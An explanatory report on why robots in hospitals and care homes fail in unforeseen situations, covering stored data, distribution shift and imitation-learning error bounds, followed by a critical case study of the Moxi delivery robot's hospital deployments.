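# Robots in hospitals and care homes: failure in unforeseen situations and the limits of stored data

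## How a care robot stores what it knows, and what counts as an unforeseen situation

Care robots are machines that help patients, residents or staff in hospitals, care homes and private homes. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, sort them by what they do. Socially assistive robots offer company and reminders. Assistive robots help a person to move, eat or wash. Service robots carry medicines or disinfect rooms. Clinicians control teleoperated robots from a distance, and surgeons operate through robotic instruments. Some of these machines leave almost every decision to a person, while others move about a ward for hours by themselves, relying on information that engineers stored in them before they started work.

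A care robot's stored data consist of all the information it has before it starts work, including maps, models of objects, scripts, numerical limits and the weights of trained neural networks (the numbers that training adjusts). The ward, however, changes from hour to hour. A situation is unforeseen for a robot when its stored data contain no adequate response to it, whether or not a nurse would find it surprising. For example, a patient hoist standing across a doorway is a familiar sight to a nurse but may be unforeseen for a robot that has to get past it.

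### Five forms of stored data

Most mobile robots start with a map. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) describes robots that worked in offices and in a large care facility for elderly people in Vienna. The team first built a fixed map of each building with a laser scanner. The robot then estimated its own position by comparing new laser readings with this map, a process called localisation. The engineers placed waypoints on the map by hand, for instance on either side of a door, and gave each connection between two waypoints the action needed to travel along it, such as ordinary driving, passing through a door or docking at the charger. They also marked no-go zones that the robot's planned routes had to avoid. In a care home, a waypoint might be outside the dining room and a no-go zone might cover the top of a staircase.

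An object model is a stored description of how a kind of object looks or what shape it has. Camera software uses it to identify what is in view. Lio, a one-armed robot for nursing homes, has storage areas for bottles, cups and plates, and *Co-Robots as Care Robots* (2020) describes two cameras whose software recognises people, objects and gestures. If engineers built the model of a cup from ordinary mugs, it may be a poor match for the lidded, two-handled beaker that a frail resident drinks from.

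A script is a fixed sequence of steps with conditions attached. In a typical ward script for guiding a visitor, the robot waits at reception, asks for the resident's name, drives to the matching waypoint, announces the arrival and returns. The unit in STRANDS was a task with a location, a maximum duration and a time window in which it had to run. A scheduler fitted the tasks into their windows and stopped or restarted any behaviour that failed or ran over time.

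Thresholds are the numbers at which a robot's behaviour changes. One sets the battery level at which the robot returns to its charger, another sets how close it may come to a person, and another sets how high the camera software's confidence must be before it classifies a shape as a human being. For hand gestures in cluttered rooms, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend that a robot wait for about one second of stable pose and apply a cautious confidence threshold, so that it does not react to gestures nobody made. But a resident with a tremor may never hold a raised hand still for a second, so the wait that prevents false reactions can also make the robot miss her gesture.

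The last form is the learned policy. A policy is the rule or network that determines a robot's next action from what it senses, and imitation learning trains one to copy recorded human demonstrations. In the basic version, behaviour cloning, people perform the task successfully, the system records pairs of observation and action, and training fits a network to reproduce the action from the observation. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the standard recipe. If a care assistant shows a robot two hundred times how to lay a meal tray, the robot keeps a set of network weights. These contain no line about trays that an engineer could read, check or correct, whereas a mistake in a map or a script can be located.

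### Brittleness and distribution shift

A brittle system performs well in the conditions its makers prepared it for and fails sharply just outside them. The clearest measurements come from vision-language-action models, large networks that take camera images and a written or spoken instruction and output robot movements. These models score very high on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied seven features of the tasks: object layout, camera position, the robot's starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background texture and sensor noise. The models were extremely sensitive to camera position and starting pose, and success dropped from 95% to below 30% under modest changes. Rewording the instruction did little harm because, as further experiments showed, the models tended to ignore it. A care robot with this flaw would tend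 to bring the usual cup even if the resident had asked for a different one.

Newer models' success rates fall less when tasks are altered. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that one model succeeded on 96.75% of the standard tasks and, without extra training, on 80.03% of 10,030 altered versions. Its success rate was 94.92% with changed lighting, 65.67% with a changed camera view and 60.77% with a changed starting pose. These kinds of change differ in difficulty, so the figures do not prove which one a model handles worst. On the same altered tasks, another model's success rate fell from 90.5% at the mildest of five difficulty levels to 56.3% at the hardest, according to *SimpleMemVLA* (2026). All these results come from simulation, where people do not accidentally bump into the robot. On a ward, a bed rail that knocked the camera a few degrees out of line would be enough to produce the kind of change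 in view that sharply reduced success in simulation.

Statistics offers a way to define what lies outside a robot's training data. Let x stand for what the robot senses and y for the right answer, which may be the name of an object or the correct movement. The training examples come from a probability distribution, P_train, which describes how often each combination of x and y occurs. What the robot encounters at work on the ward follows its own distribution, P_test. Learning methods assume that the two are the same, but Paudel (2022), in *Learning for Robot Decision Making under Distribution Shift*, notes that this is seldom true in the real world, where either the surroundings look different or their structure has changed. Distribution shift is any difference between P_train and P_test. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the data engineers used to build or train the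 system. This definition of OOD is loose, and Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, acknowledge that their field has not agreed on a precise one. They distinguish three kinds of shift, each of which can occur on a ward.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the relation between inputs and correct answers, p(y | x), stays the same. For example, a network might learn to detect walking frames from pictures taken during the day shift. When the corridor lights are dimmed at night, the correct label for a walking frame is the same, but the network receives images of a kind that was rare in its training data.

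In a label shift, the frequency of each kind of object changes but its appearance does not (p(y) changes and p(x | y) stays the same). This happens if a hospital moves the same robot from a surgical ward, where few patients use a walking frame, to a geriatric ward, where most do. Because the network was trained on data with few frames, it tends to classify a half-hidden object that could be a frame or a chair as a chair, which is usually wrong on the new ward.

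In concept shift, the correct response to the same input changes. For example, a yellow card on a closed door used to mean "knock and enter", but since Monday, under a new infection-control rule, it means "stay out". The image is identical and the correct action is now the opposite, so a better camera does not help. Most programs for flagging unfamiliar inputs do not help either, because according to Sinha and colleagues they generally catch only covariate shifts.

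The same terms apply reasonably well to hand-built data. For a laser map, P_train is the building as it was on the day it was mapped. For a script, it is the set of visits, deliveries or rounds its author had in mind.

A robot's successive inputs also tend to be similar. Training usually shuffles together images from many days and places, but during a night shift the robot works on one ward under the same lamps. If dim light causes the network to misidentify objects at two o'clock, it will still do so at five past two. Sinha and colleagues stress that this correlation over an episode breaks the usual statistical assumption of independent samples, even when nothing else is unusual. A yearly average can hide the problem, because a robot that recognises 99 objects in 100 may make most of its mistakes on a few nights.

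### Why a rare input can defeat a network when nothing has shifted

Distribution shift describes whole populations of situations, but a nurse standing next to a robot cares about whether the network's output for one particular input can be trusted. Sinha and colleagues call this the functional uncertainty view. Its goal is to map a particular trained model's domain of competence, meaning the inputs for which its individual predictions can be trusted.

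The two views give different answers when P_test equals P_train exactly, meaning that no shift has occurred. The model can still fail on rare inputs, because it is trained on only a finite sample from the distribution. Suppose, for illustration, that a resident is asleep on the corridor floor in one run out of 5,000, and that the training set holds 2,000 runs. The chance that the training set contains no example of this situation is (1 − 1/5,000)^2,000, or about 67%. Over 20,000 working runs, the robot would encounter this situation about four times on average.

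One example in the training set would not help much either. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average error, and one run in 2,000 has little effect on the average. Sinha and colleagues describe a related problem with a household robot that learns ten tasks. If engineers train it for the best average performance, it may become worse at sweeping in exchange for a larger gain at loading the dishwasher. Its average looks fine in the laboratory, but it works poorly for a user who mostly wants the floor swept.

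A network may also learn to rely on an object's usual surroundings. If cooking pans nearly always appear in kitchens in its training examples, it may miss a pan on a sofa, an example Sinha and colleagues give. Care homes are full of things in odd places, such as a cup in the bathroom or a shoe in the bed.

The confidence figure that comes with a prediction offers limited protection. Many image classifiers end in a softmax, a formula that turns the network's raw scores into percentages that add up to 100 across its classes. If a classifier with the classes bed, chair, walking frame and person is shown a hoist, it must divide the 100% among those four, because it has no class for unfamiliar objects. Sinha and colleagues report that softmax outputs are often confidently wrong on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, and a 90% confidence threshold lets such errors through.

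### A script stops, a learned policy carries on

A script covers a finite list of conditions. When something happens on the ward that is not on the list, the robot either halts because no rule applies or keeps applying the nearest rule. The STRANDS robots had a program that monitored each stretch of driving. After a failure, it tried a list of recovery behaviours in turn until one worked, and reported a failure if none did. If something pressed the bumper, a hardware cut-off stopped the motors, and the robot kept asking people nearby to push it clear until somebody did.

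A robot can also repeat itself inside its software, where nobody sees it. *Sobi* (2021), on a social service robot that patrolled a building, records a deadlock in which the system tried to recover by restarting one of its own program nodes ten times in less than three minutes. A restart counted as successful if no further recovery was necessary within a minute. Only 62.5% of restarts succeeded, mainly because of this deadlock.

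When a robot halts or repeats an action, it wastes time, but the failure is visible and, in a corridor, mostly harmless. Halting is much more dangerous when a patient is half out of bed.

A learned policy produces a movement for every camera image, even one unlike anything in its training, so it doesn't stop as a rule-based robot can when no rule applies. The movement looks as purposeful as any other. Each wrong movement also changes what the camera sees next, which can lead to further mistakes, a problem roboticists call compounding error. For example, the gripper might close a centimetre too far to the left and tip the beaker. No demonstrator ever tipped it, so the training data don't show what to do next.

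*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates an earlier bound on the expected number of mistakes a robot makes when it learns from demonstrations. Suppose a task has T steps, and at each step the policy has a probability ε of choosing a wrong action in scenes like those the demonstrators saw. The first mistake can come at any step. In the worst case, it leaves the robot in unfamiliar scenes for the rest of the task, and every remaining action is also wrong, which makes up to T mistakes. The bound is therefore T × ε × T, or T²ε. With invented values of 100 steps and an ε of 0.001, that is 10 mistakes per run. If no mistake led to others, the expected number would be 0.1.

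The quadratic bound suits choices from a fixed set of actions, but a robot's joint angles and forces vary continuously. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error in use can then exceed the error in training by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems that damp small disturbances by themselves. The result covers smooth, deterministic policies that learn only from demonstrations. A policy can avoid the problem by committing to several movements at a time ("action chunking"), drawing its movements from a richer random process, as diffusion policies do, or learning from demonstrations that spread widely enough over the possible states. In unstable systems, where small disturbances grow by themselves, neither chunking nor a diffusion policy removes the problem in general for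 a method that learns only from recorded demonstrations. A person standing up on weak legs seems closer to an unstable system than a cup on a table does.

The T²ε bound describes a worst case and is a poor forecast of what usually happens in practice. Policies that use action chunking often carry out half a second to a second of movement before they take in a new image, and the usual explanation has been that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to compound. Zeng and colleagues tested that explanation on four simulated and two real tasks. Compounding errors did matter in their experiments, but less than the fact that human demonstrators act on memory, while the policies that copy them commonly see only the last one or two camera frames. Once a policy had a long enough view of the past, the versions that reacted most often also did best. The finding also shows a second gap in the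 stored data. If a care assistant waits before offering the next sip because the resident coughed ten seconds ago, the recording shows a pause, and a policy with two frames of history cannot tell why.

The standard remedy for compounding error is DAgger (dataset aggregation), a procedure named by Ross and colleagues. Engineers run the half-trained policy, ask an expert for the right action in each situation it reached, add those answers to the training data and train again. The expected number of mistakes then grows in proportion to T rather than to T². However, the bound in the proof is uTε, where u is the extra loss that one wrong action causes if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. This is tiny for a misplaced napkin but large for a spilled cup of hot tea, because no expert can undo the damage. When u grows as large as T, DAgger loses its advantage over plain copying. DAgger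 also requires letting an unfinished policy make mistakes, which is acceptable with a dummy in a laboratory but hardly with a patient. Even modest problems, as *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out, have too many possible situations for anyone to demonstrate them all, so the corrections have to concentrate on the ones that matter most. People must choose those situations in advance, so the choice is again limited to what they foresee.

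### What varies in hospitals and care homes

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues class care homes and private homes as extreme environments for robots, meaning that conditions vary greatly from day to day, there is little technical support on site, and expectations about safety and privacy are strict. Rooms in care homes follow a few repeated types, which helps, but their contents change. Walking frames, wheelchairs, hoists, oxygen stands and shared medical equipment fill rooms and corridors, and staff move chairs and tables about. Strong differences in light and frequent occlusion, where one object hides part of another, reduce what cameras can make out. Staff rotate, and the way they work differs from shift to shift. Rules on evacuation and lifting limit where a large machine may wait, turn or dock.

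Each item on that list can make a particular form of stored data unreliable. If someone moves a table, the map is wrong. A hoist with a sling hanging from it may match no object model, and it may also hide the legs of the person behind it. A script that assumes the usual order of the medication round fails when a night nurse follows a different one. According to the review, learned models trained on public datasets often fail to carry over to care settings without extensive adaptation, and supervised models struggle with rare activities and with the atypical gestures and speech patterns common among older people. Recordings of real falls are also scarce, so there are few examples of the event that families most want a robot to notice.

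People are the hardest thing for a robot to store information about, because they change their plans. *Enhancing robot reliability for health-care facilities by means of Human-Aware Navigation Planning* (2024) gives an example from a hospital. A robot in an intensive care unit has predicted where the nurses around it are heading and planned its path accordingly. A patient deteriorates, and several of those nurses rush to the bed. Within a second or two, the robot's predictions no longer hold, just when a robot in the way could do the most harm.

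Private homes vary more than care homes in floor plan, clutter and lighting. They also have no staff, and carers' visits can be far apart. In a care home, somebody is usually nearby who can free a stuck robot or restart it after a little training. The same gap in the stored data may therefore take up two minutes of a nurse's time in a care home but leave a person in a private home alone with a robot that has stopped working.

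### Three calculations

A ward can estimate the probability that a robot's next run will bring a type of situation never seen before, even though nobody can list those situations in advance. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. The ward sorts all past runs by type of situation, counts the types that occurred exactly once, and divides that count by the total number of runs. In an invented example, a delivery robot has made 2,000 runs and 30 types of situation occurred exactly once, so the chance of a new type on the next run is about 30/2,000, or 1.5%.

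The Good-Turing estimate is based on the chance that a run drawn at random from the 2,000 on record has a type that is absent from the other 1,999. This happens only if the run belongs to one of the 30 types that occurred once, so the chance is exactly 30 in 2,000, or 1.5%. The chance that the next run will be of a new type is about the same. At 40 runs a day, that comes to about three new situations every five days on average, with at least one on a little under half of all days. The estimate has limits that matter on a ward. It is reliable only if future runs resemble the recorded ones, it depends on how finely somebody sorts situations into types, and it counts a balloon on the floor and a patient on the floor as one new situation each.

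The second calculation concerns tasks with many steps. Suppose a delivery has seventeen steps, from loading the drawer to returning to the charger, and each has a 99% chance of success, independently of the others. The whole delivery then succeeds with probability 0.99^17, or 84%, so about one in six goes wrong. A robot can therefore need help several times a day even though each step rarely fails. At 99.9% per step, 98% of deliveries succeed.

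If the robot notices each failed step and retries it once, again with a 99% chance of success, only one step in 10,000 fails both times, and the whole run succeeds 99.8% of the time. This works for random failures, such as a lift door that closed too early. But in an unforeseen situation, where the cause is a gap in the stored data, the robot meets the same hoist in the same doorway on its second attempt and will almost certainly fail again.

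The third calculation gives an upper bound on a robot's failure rate after n runs without a failure. If the true failure rate were p, the probability of n clean runs would be (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). A robot with a higher failure rate would complete n clean runs less than 5% of the time. For large n, the bound is very nearly 3/n. After 10 clean runs the bound is 26%, though the approximation gives 30%. After 300 it is 1%, and after 2,000 it is 0.15%. At 40 runs a day, a rate of 0.15% would still mean about one failure every 17 days, so claims about potentially fatal failures need far longer records.

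The formula also assumes that runs are independent and that conditions do not change. Two thousand daytime runs on one ward do not establish the failure rate at night or on the floor above. Strictly, n restarts at zero after a software update or the refurbishment of a corridor.

### Where stored data are enough

All three calculations become favourable if people can hold the environment fixed. Situations then repeat, fewer types occur only once, and a clean record remains valid because tomorrow's situations come from the same distribution as yesterday's. A machine that picks standard boxes inside a locked pharmacy cabinet comes close to this, as do parts of a ward, though not the ward as a whole. Hawes and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed map seems unsuited to a building full of moving people, but explain that localisation did not degrade because walls and other static features dominated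 what the laser measured. They also added stability where they could. The robot reset its estimated position every time it docked, because the charging station never moved, and waypoints and no-go zones kept it in areas already known to be good. Developers of care robots often want a machine that fits into the building as it is. *Lio* (2020) lists as an advantage that the robot works in existing surroundings without significant adaptation. That makes a robot easier to sell and install, but it gives up the fixed environment that makes stored data sufficient.

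Where staff cannot keep a robot's surroundings fixed, storing more data makes unforeseen situations rarer but does not eliminate them, and the harm that follows depends largely on what the robot does in the next few seconds and on who is close enough to step in. Researchers can test this claim on robots already in service, from corridor delivery to surgery. A robot that worked for months on an ordinary, unmodified ward and handled new situations without human help would be evidence against it.

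## A delivery robot in hospital corridors: Moxi

Moxi is a delivery robot that has worked in ordinary American hospitals for several years, so its record gives some idea of how a machine copes with situations its stored data don't cover. Diligent Robotics, of Austin, Texas, builds it to carry medicines, laboratory samples and supplies between departments. It weighs about 300 pounds (136 kg) and has wheels, storage compartments, one arm and a face with LED eyes. Unlike most robots of this kind, Moxi has got beyond trials. Ohneberg, Stöbich and colleagues (2023), in *Assistive robotic systems in nursing care*, identified 39 robotic systems for nursing and classed only 16% as in practical use. Serve Robotics (2026), which agreed in January 2026 to buy Diligent for $29 million in shares, put the Moxi fleet at nearly 100 robots in more than 25 hospitals.

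### One delivery, step by step

To bring a nurse on the fourth floor a medicine from the basement pharmacy, Moxi first has to determine where it is. It navigates with a front-facing camera, a rear-facing lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) and sound cues, according to *Nurse's Mechanical Helper*, a summary of a report in *Wired*. Robots with such sensors usually compare their readings with a stored map, as the STRANDS robots did. This is difficult in hospitals because floor layouts repeat. If the fourth floor has the same doors at the same intervals as the third, the readings fit both maps, and the robot must use its lift ride to determine which one applies.

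Moxi has to keep a minimum distance from the people, beds and carts it meets. If engineers set a large distance, the robot stops every few metres in a busy corridor, but with a small one it may bump into a patient who suddenly turns round. Diligent Robotics (2026) concedes that the first generation of Moxi "often had to move conservatively" for safety.

Using the lift is the hardest part of a delivery. Moxi presses the buttons with its arm, so the hospital does not have to connect its lifts to the robot. It must find the call button with its camera and press it with its gripper. When one of several cars arrives, the robot must work out which doors have opened, reach them before they close and find room inside. It then presses the button for its floor and waits. The lift may stop earlier for other passengers, so the robot has to recognise its own floor before driving out past anyone in front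 of it.

*Reinforcement Learning based Voice Interaction to Clear Path for Robots* (2022) shows two ways that people standing in a lift can keep a robot from getting in. In one, there is a free path, but the navigation program fails to find it before its time limit runs out. In the other, the passengers leave no path, and the robot gets in only if it asks them to make room and they do.

A robot that can use the lifts in one hospital may not be able to use those in another. In 2022, workers at a hospital in Elmhurst, near Chicago, were still training Moxi on their lifts, although it had learned to use lifts elsewhere. Medical Xpress (2022) reported that the robot meanwhile waited by the doors and asked aloud for help.

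A delivery can fail at the lift even if the robot makes no mistake. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) describes a simulation whose basic version treated every lift journey as a fixed delay. The researchers then made porters and robots queue for the same lifts, and compared banks of one, two and four lifts at different speeds. There was little queueing with four lifts, but with a single slow lift some requests remained incomplete in every run, whether or not robots were helping. The simulation left out ordinary passengers, who would make the queues longer.

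On the ward, Moxi may have to open a door or use a badge to enter a secure area. After the delivery, it has to return to its charger and line up with it. The charger's position is one of the more dependable entries on the map, but a parked linen cart can block the robot's way to it. The MIT Technology Review article *Vivian Chu* describes early trials in Texas in which the robot worked 22 hours a day and charged for two. That schedule left little room for delays in reaching the charger.

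### The MultiCare pilot

MultiCare, a group of 13 hospitals in Washington State, tried Moxi in five of them, with 14 robots at the peak. *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?*, a 2026 Proof News article, includes an account from Atalia Lapkin, an intensive-care nurse at Good Samaritan Hospital in Puyallup who first worked with the robot in the summer of 2023. She said it frequently got lost in the corridors and between floors, and called for help when it had to press lift buttons. It went back and forth in front of a row of lifts, unable to tell which one to take, and spun in circles if something blocked its charging spot. Eventually, she said, a person had to go round with it.

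The nurses could not see what the robot's software was doing, so the causes can only be inferred. The trouble at the lifts is consistent with difficulty matching an opening door to a place on the robot's map. If the robot reaches one lift as the doors close and then heads for the next, it may be too late again. Turning on the spot is a common recovery behaviour because it gives the sensors a fresh view in all directions. This can help a robot that has lost its position, but not one whose charger is blocked by a cart, and each further attempt drains more of the battery.

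Lapkin and her colleagues did not let Moxi carry blood samples. They feared that if the robot got lost between floors, the samples would reach the laboratory too late to be usable. Staff would then have had to discard them and repeat the tests, delaying care for patients in critical condition. The nurses carried the samples themselves or used other means, so the robot did not relieve them of one of the errands it was there to do.

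At Tacoma General, another MultiCare hospital, a nurse who asked for anonymity said Moxi had got into a lift after a colleague and wedged her into a corner. The colleague could not get out at her floor, so she rode to the robot's stop, waited for it to leave and went back down. She lost a few minutes, which could have mattered a great deal if she had been going to an emergency. Delivery robots commonly stop when somebody is very close. People can usually get round a stopped robot in a corridor, but in a lift one that weighs 300 pounds can block the only exit.

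Good Samaritan gave up Moxi in July 2024, and Tacoma General did so in August 2025. Tacoma's management told staff in an email that use of the robots "was not extensive". By then, the nurses who spoke to Proof News had almost stopped using Moxi. One nurse at Good Samaritan said they had used it most often to send candy to other floors.

Andrea Thomaz, Diligent's co-founder and chief executive, replied that MultiCare had been an important early partner. She said the pilot had helped Diligent refine how Moxi works with lifts, and that the company's engineers had spent an extended period on site. MultiCare's spokesman said the group had learned a great deal about what worked and what needed adjustment. In the statements Proof News quoted, neither disputed the individual incidents.

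### How strong the nurses' evidence is

Only a few nurses gave these accounts, two of them under their own names, and all of them worked for one hospital group. They agree that the robot struggled to find its way, so it is unlikely that Lapkin simply had bad luck. But the nurses were in dispute with their employer. Ruth Gelbach, the other named nurse, said Moxi arrived at Good Samaritan during contract negotiations in which staff were asking for extra nurses to cover their breaks, and she took the money spent on robots as a sign of what management valued. In March 2026 the Washington State Nurses Association published a mock obituary for the robot. A staffing dispute does not cause navigation failures, but it may well affect which ones people remember and how frequent they seem, and nobody offered a count of failures per delivery.

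The evidence from Reddit is weaker. Stephanie Jesso, an assistant professor of systems science at Binghamton University, found 19 users who said they had worked with Moxi, and all 19 felt negatively about it. But these users chose to post, and people who are annoyed with a robot have much more reason to write about it than colleagues who found it useful or barely noticed it. If the 19 had been a random sample of hospital staff, the formula that bounds a failure rate after a run of successes would apply here too, and would put the share of staff without a negative view below 15% with 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/19)).

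Proof News also contacted 14 hospitals that had deployed Moxi. Five confirmed that they were still using it, and the other nine did not respond. Anywhere from zero to 64% of the 14 could therefore have stopped using it.

### The company's figures

Diligent and its new owner, Serve Robotics, respond mainly with usage figures. Serve claims more than 1.25 million completed deliveries. Diligent Robotics (2024) claimed 110,000 lift rides without human intervention by November 2024, at a rate of over 20,000 a month. Diligent's announcement of August 2026 quotes an executive at Children's Hospital Los Angeles who credits Moxi with more than 40,000 deliveries and over 16,000 hours of staff time saved. The hospital has gone from two robots to three.

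These figures all come from the maker, and the customer's comments come from the maker's press release. They are still some evidence that the robot is useful. A robot that could not use lifts at all would be unlikely to reach such totals, and a hospital that pays for a third robot has presumably found a use for the first two.

The figure for hours saved is more doubtful. Saving 16,000 hours over 40,000 deliveries would mean that each delivery spared staff an average of 24 minutes. Diligent does not say whether the total accounts for the time staff spend helping the robot. Laurel Riek, a roboticist at the University of California San Diego, told Proof News that hospital workers end up babysitting such robots, for example when the robots need charging or get stuck. Ross Koppel, a professor of medical informatics at the University of Pennsylvania, pointed out that a nurse walking down a corridor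 may hear a patient gasping or notice a dangerous reading on a monitor, while a delivery robot will not.

None of the totals shows how often a person has to step in. The 20,000 successful lift rides a month could be accompanied by about 200 failed rides a month if 99% of attempts succeed, or about 2,200 if 90% do. Serve describes the 1.25 million deliveries as autonomous but does not define the word, so it is unclear how the company counts a run in which a nurse frees the robot from a doorway and it then carries on to the pharmacy.

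No independent study seems to have measured how many interventions Moxi needs per delivery. *Robotics and the Impact on Nursing Practice* (Tietze and McBride, 2020) examined three early pilots in Texas for the American Nurses Association, in collaboration with Diligent. It collected 119 staff comments, many favourable, and one hospital reported that average deliveries grew over four weeks. The three hospitals were not typical, because they had chosen to work with the company and had a reputation for welcoming innovation. *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration* (Georgadarellis, Benjamin and colleagues, 2026) cites another pilot in which Moxi delivered medicines four times as fast as people did, but the human times came from staff anecdotes. It also notes a lack of peer-reviewed evidence on how hospitals use commercial collaborative robots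 and how well these work.

A useful record would show what percentage of deliveries needed help, who helped (including any remote operator), how long the help took and where in the building it happened. It would also need to include the errands that staff never gave the robot. When nurses stop giving it urgent samples and send candy instead, late deliveries no longer matter, and the robot's record can improve even though it does less for patients.

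### Moxi 2.0 and learning from the fleet

Diligent Robotics began to roll out a second generation, Moxi 2.0, in August 2026. According to the company, the robot's computer interprets the surroundings 10 to 15 times faster than before, and the robot can resolve more unusual situations by itself. Faster perception should help with closing lift doors and with people who cross the robot's path, but the robot still needs a suitable response once it has recognised a problem such as a blocked charger.

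The new "world model" is meant to fill such gaps. In robotics, the term usually refers to a network that learns how a scene is likely to change, including because of the robot's own movements. The company uploads data from its working robots to the cloud, trains an improved version of the model there and distributes it in software updates. Between updates, Moxi 2.0 therefore still depends on stored data, though it has much more of it and the data is renewed more often.

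A fleet that makes more deliveries encounters more examples of rare events. If a person lies asleep on the corridor floor in one run out of 5,000, a fleet that has made 1.25 million deliveries would have encountered about 250 such cases. These help only if the robots recorded them and somebody worked out the right response. A log in which the robot waited until a nurse came shows that it needed help, but not necessarily what it should have done.

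Pooling data helps less with local peculiarities. One hospital's lifts may have a hidden call panel, or its staff may leave beds in a particular corner during the evening shift change. Examples of such quirks come only from that hospital, and what the model has learned from two dozen others may even lead it to the wrong action. Koppel observes that many hospitals are patchworks of buildings connected by long hallways, lifts and stairs, which make robots work harder. Diligent's announcement gave no intervention rate for either generation, so outsiders cannot yet tell how much the fleet data have helped.

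### Why staff stop using a robot

The same robot can do well on one ward and badly on another in the same hospital. Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008), in *Robots in organizations*, conducted an ethnographic study of a hospital with an autonomous delivery robot, observing staff at work and talking to them about it. According to Boinot's summary in *A robot as a co-worker?*, staff on the post-natal unit regarded the robot as a useful colleague. They had fewer critical situations and fewer things to do at once, and somebody was always available to load the linen. Staff on a ward with more emergencies and more multitasking hardly tolerated it. A robot that needs attention at the wrong moment disrupts a hectic ward much more than a calm one, even if it makes the same number of mistakes on both.

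*How socio-technical factors can undermine expectations of human-robot cooperation in hospitals* (Tornbjerg and Kanstrup, 2021) describes staff giving up on robots in the basement of a Danish hospital. The hospital had installed the mobile robots in 2016 to pull heavy carts of cutlery for the kitchen staff. Tornbjerg and Kanstrup interviewed 26 employees in May 2020 and watched two of the robots at work. The robots stopped whenever a person or an object came too close. If they could not get round an obstacle, they waited for it to disappear, which could take so long that they ran low on power. Staff could see a robot's position on a tablet, but not what it was doing or why it had stopped.

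Eight of the 16 kitchen workers interviewed had gone back to doing the robots' jobs themselves. The porters liked the robots even less, since they gained nothing from them and got stuck behind them in the narrow corridors. It was fairly common for frustrated workers to switch the robots off, lock them in rooms or pour food into them. When a cart failed to arrive, a kitchen worker could not know whether the cause was a technical fault, a box on the floor or interference by a porter, and somebody had to fetch the cart in any case. The hospital had not run a pilot, which might have revealed some of these problems before staff lost confidence.

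Rasmussen, Schneider-Kamp and colleagues (2024), in *New colleague or gimmick hurdle?*, looked for such reactions in 40 studies of hospital employees and robots. One employee, who had seen robots fail to follow instructions, said, "If I want something done, I will do it myself." The reviewers have low confidence in the finding that staff consider robots unreliable and feel uncomfortable using them, because only two studies contributed to it. One of these is another Danish study with Tornbjerg as its first author, so it adds little independent support. The reviewers have high confidence in the finding that robots can increase workload and errors, which is based on five studies.

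Early failures do not always lead staff to abandon a robot. In nine of the review's studies, initial scepticism or neglect faded as employees got to know the robot, and four found that people tolerated inconvenience if the robot was useful to them. A study of pharmacy robots in intensive care units reported both findings and was also one of the two studies on unreliability. At MultiCare, however, the nurses already had another way to move small items between floors, so they had little reason to be patient.

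### Narrower tasks and prepared buildings

Both Good Samaritan and Tacoma General had pneumatic tubes, which use air pressure to drive capsules through pipes between stations. The technology is at least 150 years old. A tube system needs very little stored data because the pipe determines the route and no visitor, bed or cleaning cart can get in the way. A capsule can jam, but engineers know in advance nearly everything it will meet. Thomaz objects that tubes move small, urgent items between fixed points, while Moxi handles bulkier loads and deliveries with several stops. That distinction is fair, and it suggests sending blood samples by tube and using the robot for supplies that can safely arrive half an hour late.

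Automated dispensing cabinets follow the same principle. The nurse comes to the cabinet, which only has to release the right medicine and track the stock. Georgadarellis and colleagues cite an average saving of 32 minutes per eight-hour shift on dispensing and preparing medicines. In their own study, they watched nurses for 53 hours on several types of hospital unit and listed 78 barriers to robots and other technology, including equipment that nobody returns to its place. They conclude that robots currently suit background tasks best.

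A hospital can also prepare a ward for a mobile robot. In the Texas pilots that Tietze and McBride describe, one hospital mapped its linen deliveries step by step, standardised them and put hooks on doors so that Moxi could hang up the clean linen. Another built boxes that the robot could open. At the third, charge nurses (the nurses who run a shift) drew up forms listing each patient's procedures and supply needs, and engineers used the forms to program the robot, which gave it new stored data every shift.

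One pilot saved money on linen and another spent more, partly because of where the script had Moxi leave it. Unused linen left in a patient's room added to the cost, whereas unused linen left in a protected spot outside could go to the next patient. Simple changes to the workflow could fix this once somebody noticed the problem.

Moxi's task seems to have become narrower since the early trials, when its gripper picked up supplies such as syringes and the robot dropped them off in drawers outside patients' rooms. In the later description by Proof News, staff put the supplies into the robot's compartments, and the arm handles doors and lifts. Grasping many kinds of small object is a much more varied job than pressing buttons. But Diligent now advertises that Moxi needs no changes to the building, so the robot has to deal with corridors and lifts as they are.

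Preparing a building for robots does not work if people or robots ignore the preparations. The Danish hospital marked robot lanes at the corridor junctions so that people would know where the machines would drive. But the robots regularly left the lanes to avoid porters' trucks, pedestrians, cyclists and things on the floor. Staff who had expected them to keep to their lanes became more annoyed than before.

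Giving robots priority can also shift the problem onto staff. At a Norwegian hospital with automated transport vehicles, nobody had planned for a robot and a patient needing the same lift at once. In a study that Rasmussen and colleagues quote, a nurse there describes being in a lift with a patient from the recovery unit when a robot's call overrode hers. They had to get out in the basement and wait until the robot had finished.

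The 2026 bed mover from the German company Neura Robotics carries only empty beds, so porters still move beds with patients in them. With no patient on board, nobody can fall out or pull on an infusion line, and the robot can stop without putting its load at risk. Its use must be validated against each hospital's floor plan, which can show beforehand whether a bed will fit through each doorway and round each corner, but not whether somebody has left a hoist in the corridor that morning. A bed that stops behind the hoist takes up far more room than Moxi would.

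## A mobile robot working for weeks in a Vienna care hospital

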